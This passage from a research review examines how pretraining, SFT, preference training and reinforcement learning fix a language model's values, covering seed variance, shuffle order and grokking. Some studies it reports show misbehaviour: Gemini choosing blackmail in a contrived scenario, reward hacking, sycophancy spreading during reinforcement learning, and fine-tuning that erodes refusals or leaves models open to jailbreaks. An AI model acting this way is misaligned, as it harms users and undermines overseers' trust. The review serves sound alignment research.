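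The later stages used DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one set of paths, the model went through Republican SFT, then Democratic DPO, then GRPO. It ended with the same overall preference whether the GRPO data were entirely Republican or 80% to 100% Democratic. To predict that preference, a developer would need to know the earlier stages as well as the final stage's data.

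### Gemini with and without its later training

These experiments used small models and public datasets. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) examines much larger commercial systems. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them only on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

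The tests included harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and dilemmas in which a model could make a harmful choice. In a coding task, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and an automated grader checked whether it cheated. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Contrary to the team's expectations, the SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly on these tests.

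This is good evidence that Gemini's later training did little to change its average behaviour on these tests. Google DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families and notes that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Many of the behaviours the graders flagged in the user prompts were also probably false positives, which would make any two models look more alike.

Readers of the post raised two further objections. One was that the comparison includes no model without SFT, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. The other was that Gemini's reinforcement learning might be weak on safety, in which case a company with a stronger procedure could see more change. Although their averages match, the two models might also respond differently to further training, as the models that Lu and colleagues compared did.

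A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), begins to separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash in several runs on the same 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, but with answers written by a different model each time. They measured three traits of Gemini: refusing to believe that the year is 2026, choosing blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress after repeated criticism.

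The blackmail and the confusion about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when other companies' models had, so those two traits came mostly from the SFT answers. Distress declined with the new prompts no matter which model wrote the answers, so it seemed to depend on something specific to Gemini's usual SFT prompts.

Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's original ones removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play. The remaining answers apparently contained enough of Gemini's character for the model to acquire both behaviors anyway.

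This matters for experiments that need a neutral starting point. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), for example, tried to avoid giving its models values during SFT by removing every example that an automated judge considered relevant to any of 66 values. If values can spread through unrelated examples, as these traits did, the models may be less neutral than intended.

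The finding also complicates the idea that values originate in SFT. Companies often use an existing assistant to write SFT answers for the next one. If the older assistant gained a trait from reinforcement learning, the new model can acquire it during SFT, and the trait will look early even though it first arose late in the older model's training.

### Answers that narrow during SFT

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, looked for early fixing in a much simpler behaviour, how models choose random numbers. One task asks for a random digit from 0 to 9. The researchers started the model's reply in 100 ways, such as "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each. They did this for 15 tasks at four stages of two open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

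Before SFT, the model's answers depended heavily on the opening words, so one opening might lead mostly to 7 and another mostly to 1. After SFT, the model gave nearly the same distribution of answers whatever the opening. This distribution closely resembled one that the pretrained model had produced for a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues call the earlier one the seed distribution, comparing the process to a liquid crystallising around a seed crystal.

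DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly strengthened favourites that were already present after SFT. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the options that made up the most likely 90% of the seed distribution. By the final stage, this probability was about 43% higher in OLMo 2 and 28% higher in Tulu 3 than the pretrained model's average. The exception was choosing a number from 1 to 500, where probability did not concentrate on the earlier favourites.

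This is a clear case of early fixing, but the evidence that SFT selects an existing distribution is weaker than the evidence that it narrows the answers. Samanta and colleagues picked the seed distribution after seeing the SFT model's answers, by searching 100 candidates for the closest match. They have not shown that anyone could identify it beforehand.

They also found that a distribution from one model family's pretrained version could predict where the other family's answers would settle. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it would be if the families had been trained independently, because the Tulu 3 SFT data was also used to train Olmo models, and shared data could explain much of the agreement. Choosing random digits is also very different from expressing values, and for open-ended tasks such as inventing metaphors, the researchers couldn't find a matching distribution in the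 pretrained model.

### Stereotypes that form in pretraining

Some tendencies settle even before SFT. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social stereotypes at more than 780 checkpoints, including checkpoints from the full training of three OLMo 2 models. They tested pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher length-adjusted probability.

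In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply during the first 6.82% of pretraining, as the model acquired basic language ability. After that, the overall score stayed fairly stable through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Models also tended to prefer stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in their pretraining text. This correlation was absent at the start but present from step 2,000 onwards.

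Post-training changed individual biases modestly and in different directions. The average preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. In all three models, gender stereotypes remained the strongest, followed by those about professions and then race.

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether post-training had changed the mechanism behind the bias. They disrupted the model's representation of the words that name the group, which weakened its preference, and then restored one internal state at a time to see how much of the preference returned. States from the pretrained model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own states did. This makes it less likely that post-training replaced the old mechanism with a new one that happened to give the same score.

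The finding that stereotypes become fixed early is compatible with the large changes in stance that Bhatia and colleagues found during SFT, because the two studies measure different things. A model can keep giving "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" in a sentence about Italy and still refuse to call Italians lazy when a user asks. SFT may change which tendencies a model expresses as an assistant more easily than it changes the model's underlying associations.

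Ten pretraining runs of Pythia with different seeds followed similar paths, and their final overall scores on one test differed by at most 3.94 percentage points. Scores on the test's category for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs and may be due more to the small sample than to differences between the models.

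### Traits that change during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can still introduce traits that SFT did not establish. One example is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied a less obvious example, in which a trait spreads because it tends to occur in rewarded answers, even though the reward does not depend on it.

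Let $s$ be the trait score of an answer, and let $\omega_t$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If an answer's trait score doesn't change during training, the average level of the trait, $T_t$, changes by

$$\Delta T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic ($s = 1$) and the rest are not ($s = 0$). If a step makes each sycophantic answer 10% more likely and each other answer 10% less likely, the covariance is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.05$, so sycophancy rises from 50% to 55%.

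The researchers trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's guess, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the guess was right and ran each condition with three seeds. To measure sycophancy, they changed which wrong answer the user suggested and checked whether the model's answer changed with it.

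| How often the user's guess was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong guess |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each condition |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, copying the user's guess beats answering at random only if the user is right more than 25% of the time. A model can also earn the reward by learning arithmetic, and a control group that saw no guesses in training learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The result may depend on which strategy a run learns first, although Soubki and colleagues did not test this explanation.

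This is the clearest evidence of later change among these studies, but it also shows inconsistency between runs. The three runs in each condition started from the same model, yet some became almost completely sycophantic and others did not. Each run's random seed determined both its training questions and its sampled answers, so small differences in either could have caused the split. The model is tiny, the task is artificial, and three runs per condition are too few to estimate rates precisely.

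The Price equation matched the final change in sycophancy to within 0.016, averaged over seeds. But calculating $\omega_t$ requires the model from after the step, so the equation can explain a change afterwards but can't predict it. A developer who wanted to catch this kind of sycophancy would have to keep testing for it throughout reinforcement learning, even if the model showed none after SFT.

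## How much the outcome varies between near-identical runs

In the sycophancy experiment by Soubki and colleagues, runs that started from the same model produced very different results. Other near-identical runs produce almost the same result. How much the results differ depends on what varies between the runs, which could be the pretraining seed, the last text used in training before fine-tuning, the shuffling of the fine-tuning data, or the order of whole datasets.

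### Pretraining seeds that match on loss

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in seed, which set the initial weights and the data order. The models learned about a world of 5,175 cities from statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The text never gave these cities' coordinates, so each model had to infer a map from the relations.

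During fine-tuning, a model then learned a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join two cities. All four cities in a training question came from the same region, either the Americas or the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the regions, so a model had to place both regions on one map to answer them well. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

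The models' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but their best accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models whose pretraining never connected the two regions reached at most 0.20. Yang and Park therefore counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, and 216 of the 278 models fell short. Ordinary testing would have missed most of these failures, because the median model scored 0.89 on new questions within one region. Selecting models by lowest loss would have worked about as well as selecting at random, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalised best.

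Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the checkpoint at which each first reached a certain loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it had a correlation of 0.84 with the same model's accuracy after full pretraining. Some models reached that loss only near the end of pretraining, which raises the correlation somewhat, but this is the pattern expected under high path dependence. A developer would have to fine-tune the checkpoint to learn how a run would end, because the checkpoint's loss is a poor predictor.

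### How much of the variance comes from pretraining

A different fine-tuning seed also changes the result, so Yang and Park repeated fine-tuning several times on the same pretrained models. The share of the variance due to pretraining is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between pretrained models and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

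With seven pretrained models and 14 fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. But Yang and Park chose the seven to cover the full range of results, and two came from the 15 models that generalised best, which are only 5% of all the models. Choosing extreme cases increases $\sigma_b$, and the median accuracies of these seven have a standard deviation of about 0.13. In a random sample of 43 models with 10 fine-tuning seeds each, $\sigma_b$ was only 0.036, $\sigma_w$ was 0.021, and the pretraining seed's share fell to 73.6%. This is the better estimate for a typical model, and the pretraining seed is still the main source of variation.

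The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the threshold. Of the seven chosen models, the two best never scored below 0.31 and the two worst never scored above 0.10. One of the three in between scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the seed, so a single fine-tuning run could have produced either a clear failure or a moderate success.

Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained a model with every combination of one seed's initial weights and another's data order. A seed's score with its own weights and data order barely predicted how well its weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other weights. They ran each combination only once, but the results suggest that developers can't count on initial weights that did well once to do well again with new data.

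### Moving a representation from one model to another

Yang and Park propose that each seed produces a different internal map of the cities, and that this map determines what fine-tuning can achieve. They first tested this by giving the models each city's true coordinates during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but it stayed at 0.17 when the coordinates were shuffled between cities, so the models needed the correct coordinates and not just an extra label for each city.

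They then copied a map from a model that generalised well, the teacher, to one that did not. Further pretraining added a penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2,$$

where $h_5$ is the model's internal state after its fifth layer. The penalty pulled the weaker model's internal states towards the teacher's. Two models that had scored below 0.10 reached 0.28 and 0.27 after fine-tuning. When Yang and Park instead trained the same two models to match the teacher's next-word probabilities, their outputs became more like the teacher's, but their accuracy stayed at 0.07.

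This is strong evidence that the representation helps cause generalisation, although it doesn't explain all of the difference. The weaker models stayed far below 0.90, and the method worked well only if the penalty was kept on during fine-tuning. Without it, one model rose to 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13.

Yang and Park found a similar effect in the public Pythia runs with different seeds. They fine-tuned the models on facts about which city an invented person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked which country each person lives in, testing only people whose two facts the models had never had to combine. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter model. Copying a stronger seed's deep-layer states into the weakest seed raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when a penalty held the model near its own original states.

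Both tasks have right answers, and neither involves values. A comparable question about values would be whether a model trained to express uncertainty about medicine also does so about law. The pretraining seed could plausibly affect this too, but Yang and Park didn't test anything like it.

### The last data before fine-tuning

Pretrained models can also differ in the last text they read. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, six copies of one model scored almost alike after SFT and then lost different amounts of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The copies branched off after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining, so the final 500 million tokens added only about 1%. Lu and colleagues measured the loss as

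$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{after}},$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. This separates how much refusal a model starts with from how much later training removes. They ran SFT and the later training with three seeds.

| Later training | Refusal lost after web text (points) | Refusal lost after safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
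| DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B instead of OLMo 2 1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In the reinforcement-learning runs, the reward depended only on correct arithmetic. Both copies learned to find greatest common divisors about equally well, with accuracies of 59.4% and 58.7%, so learning less does not explain why the safety copy kept more of its refusals.

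Another copy was trained on text about values and AI governance. This text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but didn't consistently protect refusal, so the models probably weren't just memorising the wording of refusals. Mathematical text and a differently filtered set of web pages didn't protect refusal either, but synthetic educational text did on some tests.

The protection shrank as the final text became a smaller part of pretraining. It was 9.1 points when the text added 1%, 3.0 points when it added 0.1%, and 0.5 points when it added about 0.01%. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because its standard deviation across seeds was 4.5 points.

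Changing the random seed made little difference in the main DPO comparison. The drop in refusals differed by 8.2 points between the web copy and the safety copy, while its standard deviation across three seeds was 0.8 points for the web copy and 0.1 for the safety copy. A developer who repeated only the fine-tuning would have seen very consistent results and might have attributed them entirely to the fine-tuning data.

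The effect seems specific to refusal. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had not become better at recognising danger. Lu and colleagues also tested sycophancy, but the ranking of the copies changed with the scoring method. Tests of personas and values showed no consistent pattern.

### How shuffling alone changes a run

Two fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights and use the same examples can still differ because of batch order. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this effect is larger with common optimisers than with plain gradient descent.

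In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the batch's gradient multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. If $\eta$ is small, the weights barely move over a short stretch of training, so each batch has nearly the same gradient wherever it comes in the order, and reordering the batches barely changes the sum of the updates. The small remaining difference is proportional to $\eta^2$ and arises because each step slightly changes the gradients of later batches.

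Momentum adds a running average $m$ of past gradients:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how slowly old gradients fade and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. A gradient $g$ enters the average with weight $1-\beta$ and keeps contributing to later updates as it fades. By the end of a stretch of $K$ steps, the gradient from step $r$ has moved the weights by

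$$-\eta\,(1-\beta^{K-r+1})\,g.$$

By the end of a 16-step run with momentum $\beta = 0.9$, the first batch has had 81% of its full effect and the last batch only 10%. Swapping them therefore changes the result by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, whereas under plain gradient descent the change is proportional to $\eta^2$. Sweeney's measurements on Pythia-1B fit this closely, with exponents of 0.998 for momentum and 1.988 for plain gradient descent. AdamW also keeps a running average of gradients and behaves similarly.

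The calculation covers only a short stretch of training. If training continues, the last batch's gradient stays in the running average and keeps affecting the weights. With $\beta = 0.9$, any gradient reaches 99% of its full effect after 44 steps, so in a long run this imbalance applies mainly to the final few dozen batches. Sweeney also notes that independent reshuffling can average out the effect across stretches.

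Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, split 50/50 and 70/30, with 25 shuffles of each. The table shows the gap between the two mixtures in loss on held-out text. The last column uses Sweeney's formula to estimate how many shuffles of each mixture would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The formula is about $15.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across shuffles and $\Delta$ is the true gap.

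| Learning rate | Average gap | Standard deviation across shuffles | Single-shuffle comparisons that reversed the sign | Shuffles needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% | 174 |

At the highest learning rate, comparing one run of each mixture was little more reliable than chance for identifying which was better. Even 25 shuffles were too few to tell, because the average gap was only about one standard error from zero. These differences in loss are all tiny. They matter to someone choosing between two similar mixtures, but they don't show that shuffling changes what a model values.

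### The order of preference sources

In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) prove that reordering whole datasets has no effect under ideal conditions. They train on one preference source at a time, using the model from the previous stage as both the starting point and the reference in the loss.

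The loss depends only on how training changes the relative log-probabilities of answers. At the optimum, source $i$ therefore adds a fixed amount $f_i(x,y)$ to the log-probability of answer $y$, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. After training on a set of sources $S$,

$$\log \pi_S(y|x) = \log \pi_0(y|x) + \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x,y) - \log Z_S(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $Z_S(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum is the same in any order.

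The proof requires every stage to reach a unique optimum, which real training rarely does. DPO may not have one, because if the same response in a pair is always labelled as preferred, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Tamine and colleagues mainly used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which avoids this problem by setting a target margin of one half.

They tested the prediction on four small models. They divided UltraFeedback into nine sources by where the prompts came from, then trained on groups of three, six and nine sources, each in three different orders. On 512 held-out pairs, they measured how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers differed between the trained models. As a baseline, they trained three times in the same order with different seeds.

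Reordering the sources never produced more than twice the difference that retraining did. Order may therefore have a real effect, but not one much larger than the ordinary noise between runs. Training on all the sources together gave similar results to training on them in sequence. In the smallest model, the two methods differed on which answer was more likely for only 1.3% of pairs with three sources and 3.0% with nine.

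UltraFeedback's sources share one rating scheme, so they probably conflict much less than datasets built to teach opposite values. In the political preference experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, training on opposing data in earlier stages affected a model's final preferences, but those runs also changed the training algorithm between stages. The order of sources probably matters little when they reward similar behaviour, but this may not hold when they reward different behaviour.

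### Safety behaviour and values across seeds

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data made them more likely to answer harmful requests. Safety declined much more in some categories of harm than in others, and the pattern was similar in both models and across the harmless datasets. This suggests that the same safeguards may be the weakest in different models.

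In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the loss of safety varies with the random seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

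Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, two seeds gave scores of 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. This difference includes randomness in both training and the sampled answers. Fraser and colleagues also tested the models with random sampling turned off, so that differences between seeds could come only from training. The direction of the change was predictable, but a single run could make a small difference between two fine-tuning methods look real.

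*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* provides the most direct evidence on values. It repeated its party-preference experiments with three seeds on three models. Unbalanced training data amplified the model's preference in the same general way with each seed. DPO gave more consistent results than SFT in all three models, though it did not always make later reinforcement learning more consistent. Three seeds are too few to detect rare exceptions, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the main pattern was an accident of one run.

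Other repeated runs show how much the variation depends on the size of the effect:

- *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned a model five times on different samples of synthetic documents. The results varied little compared with the effects of interest, which were typically differences of 0.3 to 0.6 in how often a behaviour occurred.
- *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a model's actions depend more on its written reasoning. Three runs that rewarded only accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while three that rewarded faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average difference between the two rewards was 0.056, less than a third of the range among the accuracy runs.
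- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning with only the seed changed and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that identically trained models fail on different prompts even when their overall safety scores are similar. They also found that the pretraining run affects which prompts a model fails on more than the pretraining data does.

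### Why a stable order can lead to different endpoints

None of this contradicts the finding by Gao and colleagues that repeated runs learn preferences in a similar order. The rank correlation between two runs can be perfect even when one learns much less than the other. Suppose all margins rise along curves of the same shape, and a preference counts as learned when its margin passes 0.4:

| Preference | Final margin, run A | Final margin, run B |
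|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Correct arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The rank correlation between the two runs is 1, even though only run A learns to admit ignorance. Both runs learn tone first and arithmetic second, and admitting ignorance ranks last in both.

Runs can also agree on familiar kinds of examples but differ on new ones. In Yang and Park's experiment, most models learned to answer questions within one region, including many that failed on mixed questions. All of these models could have shown the same learning order within regions, so measuring only that order might not have revealed which ones would generalise. Testing on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback has the same weakness, because they come from the same dataset as the training pairs.

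Gao and colleagues also started all runs of each model from the same pretrained weights, so they did not vary the pretraining seed, which had the largest effect in Yang and Park's experiment. But they found similar orders in four models with different pretraining, which suggests that the rough order may be more stable than the final behaviour. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning the ten public seeds of Pythia on the same preference pairs, then comparing the learned steps and the models' answers to requests unlike any in the training data.

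## Grokking and whether it could overturn an early reading

Grokking could make an early test result obsolete even if repeated runs agree, because a network that groks starts to generalise only long after it has fitted its training data. Whether this could happen in preference training depends on what causes the delay and how long it lasts.

### A million steps of modular division

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to complete arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to infer the structure from the equations. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half.

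The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy hardly rose before step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. With the usual batch size of 512, a million steps is more than 100,000 passes through the training data.

The delay was longest when data was scarce. On another task, with 25% to 30% of the table available for training, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most other changes to training.

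### Progress before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how the finished network did it. The network turns each number into an angle, combines the angles using trigonometric identities and reads off the answer. It does this at five frequencies, each a different rate at which the angle increases with the number.

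They then went back to earlier checkpoints with two measures. The restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only those five frequencies, so it falls as the general solution forms. The excluded loss is the error on the training data after removing the five frequencies, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers. These measures divided training into three phases:

| Passes through the data | Phase | What happened |
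|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, but the network did not yet use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The general solution grew while training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

The general solution therefore formed well before test accuracy jumped. Both solutions fit the training data, but the general one needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised one. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

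Measuring this hidden progress would help someone monitor a model's values, but it is hard to do in advance. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. An equivalent measure for honesty would require knowing how the finished model implements it.

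### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, estimate how long weight decay takes to remove the memorised solution. Let $V$ be the sum of the squared weights, with the value $V_{\text{mem}}$ when the network has memorised the training data and $V_{\text{post}}$ after it has generalised. Their law is

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}\right),$$

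where $T_{\text{mem}}$ and $T_{\text{grok}}$ are the steps at which training and test accuracy pass 99%, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the law holds only up to a constant factor.

A simple argument gives a value for the constant. Once the network fits the training data, the gradient is close to zero and weight decay is the main remaining force. Each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. The squared weights then shrink by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step, so

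$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}.$$

In their main experiment, ten networks learned addition modulo 97 with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$. On average, $V_{\text{mem}}$ was about 3,700 and $V_{\text{post}}$ about 300, so the logarithm is 2.5 and the predicted delay is about 1,260 steps. The measured delay was 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 186. Truong and colleagues say that their predictions use a fitted rate of 0.0014 per step, but the delays they print fit a rate of $2\eta\lambda$, or 0.002, much better.

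The formula also predicts the delay fairly well when weight decay changes. If it were exact, the delay multiplied by $\lambda$ and divided by the logarithm would always be 500. For $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1, the measured averages ranged from 434 to 625. No network grokked within 15,000 steps when $\lambda$ was 0.01 or below. Those runs were probably too short to show whether grokking would occur, because the formula predicts a delay of roughly 100,000 steps at 0.01. A $\lambda$ of 5 prevented grokking.

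These runs illustrate low path dependence. All ten networks reached the same behaviour between steps 1,600 and 2,200, so a run's final behaviour could be predicted well from another finished run, but poorly from its own checkpoint at step 1,000. The networks were less alike internally. In a separate analysis of five seeds, the number of frequencies in the finished network ranged from 11 to 21, so a progress measure built for one run might not suit another.

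Truong and colleagues can also use the first 100 steps after memorisation to estimate the delay. Over 60 seeds, the estimates were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 were too long. This partly provides the forecast that Nanda and colleagues lacked, but it is calibrated on one arithmetic task.

### A proof for ridge regression

The mechanism can occur without a multi-layer neural network. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Their model has more features than training examples, so the data don't fully determine the weights.

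We can split the weights into two parts. Gradient descent quickly adjusts the part that affects predictions on the training examples. The other part doesn't affect those predictions, so it gets no gradient from the data and only weight decay changes it. After $t$ steps, it has shrunk to $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of its random starting value. Predictions on new examples do depend on this part, so the leftover randomness causes test errors until weight decay has removed most of it.

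For normally distributed features and a target function with weights of length 1, the test error stays above a threshold $c$ until at least step

$$t_2 \ge \frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{8mc},$$

where $m$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of examples and $\nu^2$ the variance of the starting weights. The bound applies when $\eta\lambda$ is at most 0.01. With Xu and colleagues' default values of $m = 1000$, $n = 100$, $\nu^2 = 1$, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, and a threshold of 0.01, the test error stays high for at least 12,000 steps. Their upper bound for the training error to fall below the same threshold comes to roughly 1,500 steps.

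The dependence on $1/\eta\lambda$ is the same as in the delay law. The proof covers only linear models, but Xu and colleagues found that these settings had qualitatively similar effects in two-layer neural networks.

### The same calculation for preference training

DPO uses very different settings. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) both use a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ with no weight decay. The first trains for two passes through the data and the second for three. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) also uses no weight decay, and its main runs last one pass, or about 2,031 steps.

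With no weight decay, the predicted delay is infinite, so the table also shows the predicted delay if a developer added some. It assumes that the weights would have to shrink as much as they did in the arithmetic experiment.

| Training | Learning rate $\eta$ | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Predicted delay (steps) | Typical run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.001 | 1 | 1,260 | up to 50,000 |
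| DPO | 0.0000005 | 0.1 | 25 million | about 1,000 |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 250 million | about 1,000 |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 0 | never | about 1,000 |
| SFT | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 420,000 | about 30,000 |

The SFT row uses the learning rate and run length from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, which also used no weight decay for SFT.

Weight decay would shrink the weights by only 0.005% in 1,000 DPO steps with $\lambda$ at 0.1, whereas the weights in the arithmetic networks shrank by about 72%. Even if the squared weights had to fall by only a tenth, weight decay would need about a million steps at these settings.

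Extrapolating from a learning rate of 0.001 to one 2,000 times smaller is risky, but existing evidence suggests that the formula underestimates how many steps grokking takes at low rates. When Truong and colleagues reduced the learning rate to 0.0001, four of five networks grokked, after about 100,000 steps on average. With the weights from the main experiment, the formula predicts about 12,600 steps.

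Ordinary DPO also stops well before the memorisation that precedes grokking. Chen and colleagues' Pythia run shows this, because it left many training pairs uncorrected. Gao and colleagues' runs don't look like grokking either, because the models learned many held-out pairs early and kept learning others throughout training.

Grokking through weight decay is therefore unrealistic in a standard DPO run. It is more plausible with thousands of passes over a small dataset at a high learning rate. With LoRA, for example, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would give a delay of about 25,000 steps. However, weight decay in LoRA shrinks the added matrices, which moves the model back towards its starting point, so the late change might be a partial loss of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

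### Grokking without weight decay

The delay law covers only one route to grokking. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, which they chose to show how late generalisation could begin. Nanda and colleagues trained for only 40,000 steps, which may be one reason their networks never grokked without regularisation. Xu and colleagues cite another explanation, by Prieto and colleagues, that rounding errors in calculating probabilities can stop learning before the network generalises.

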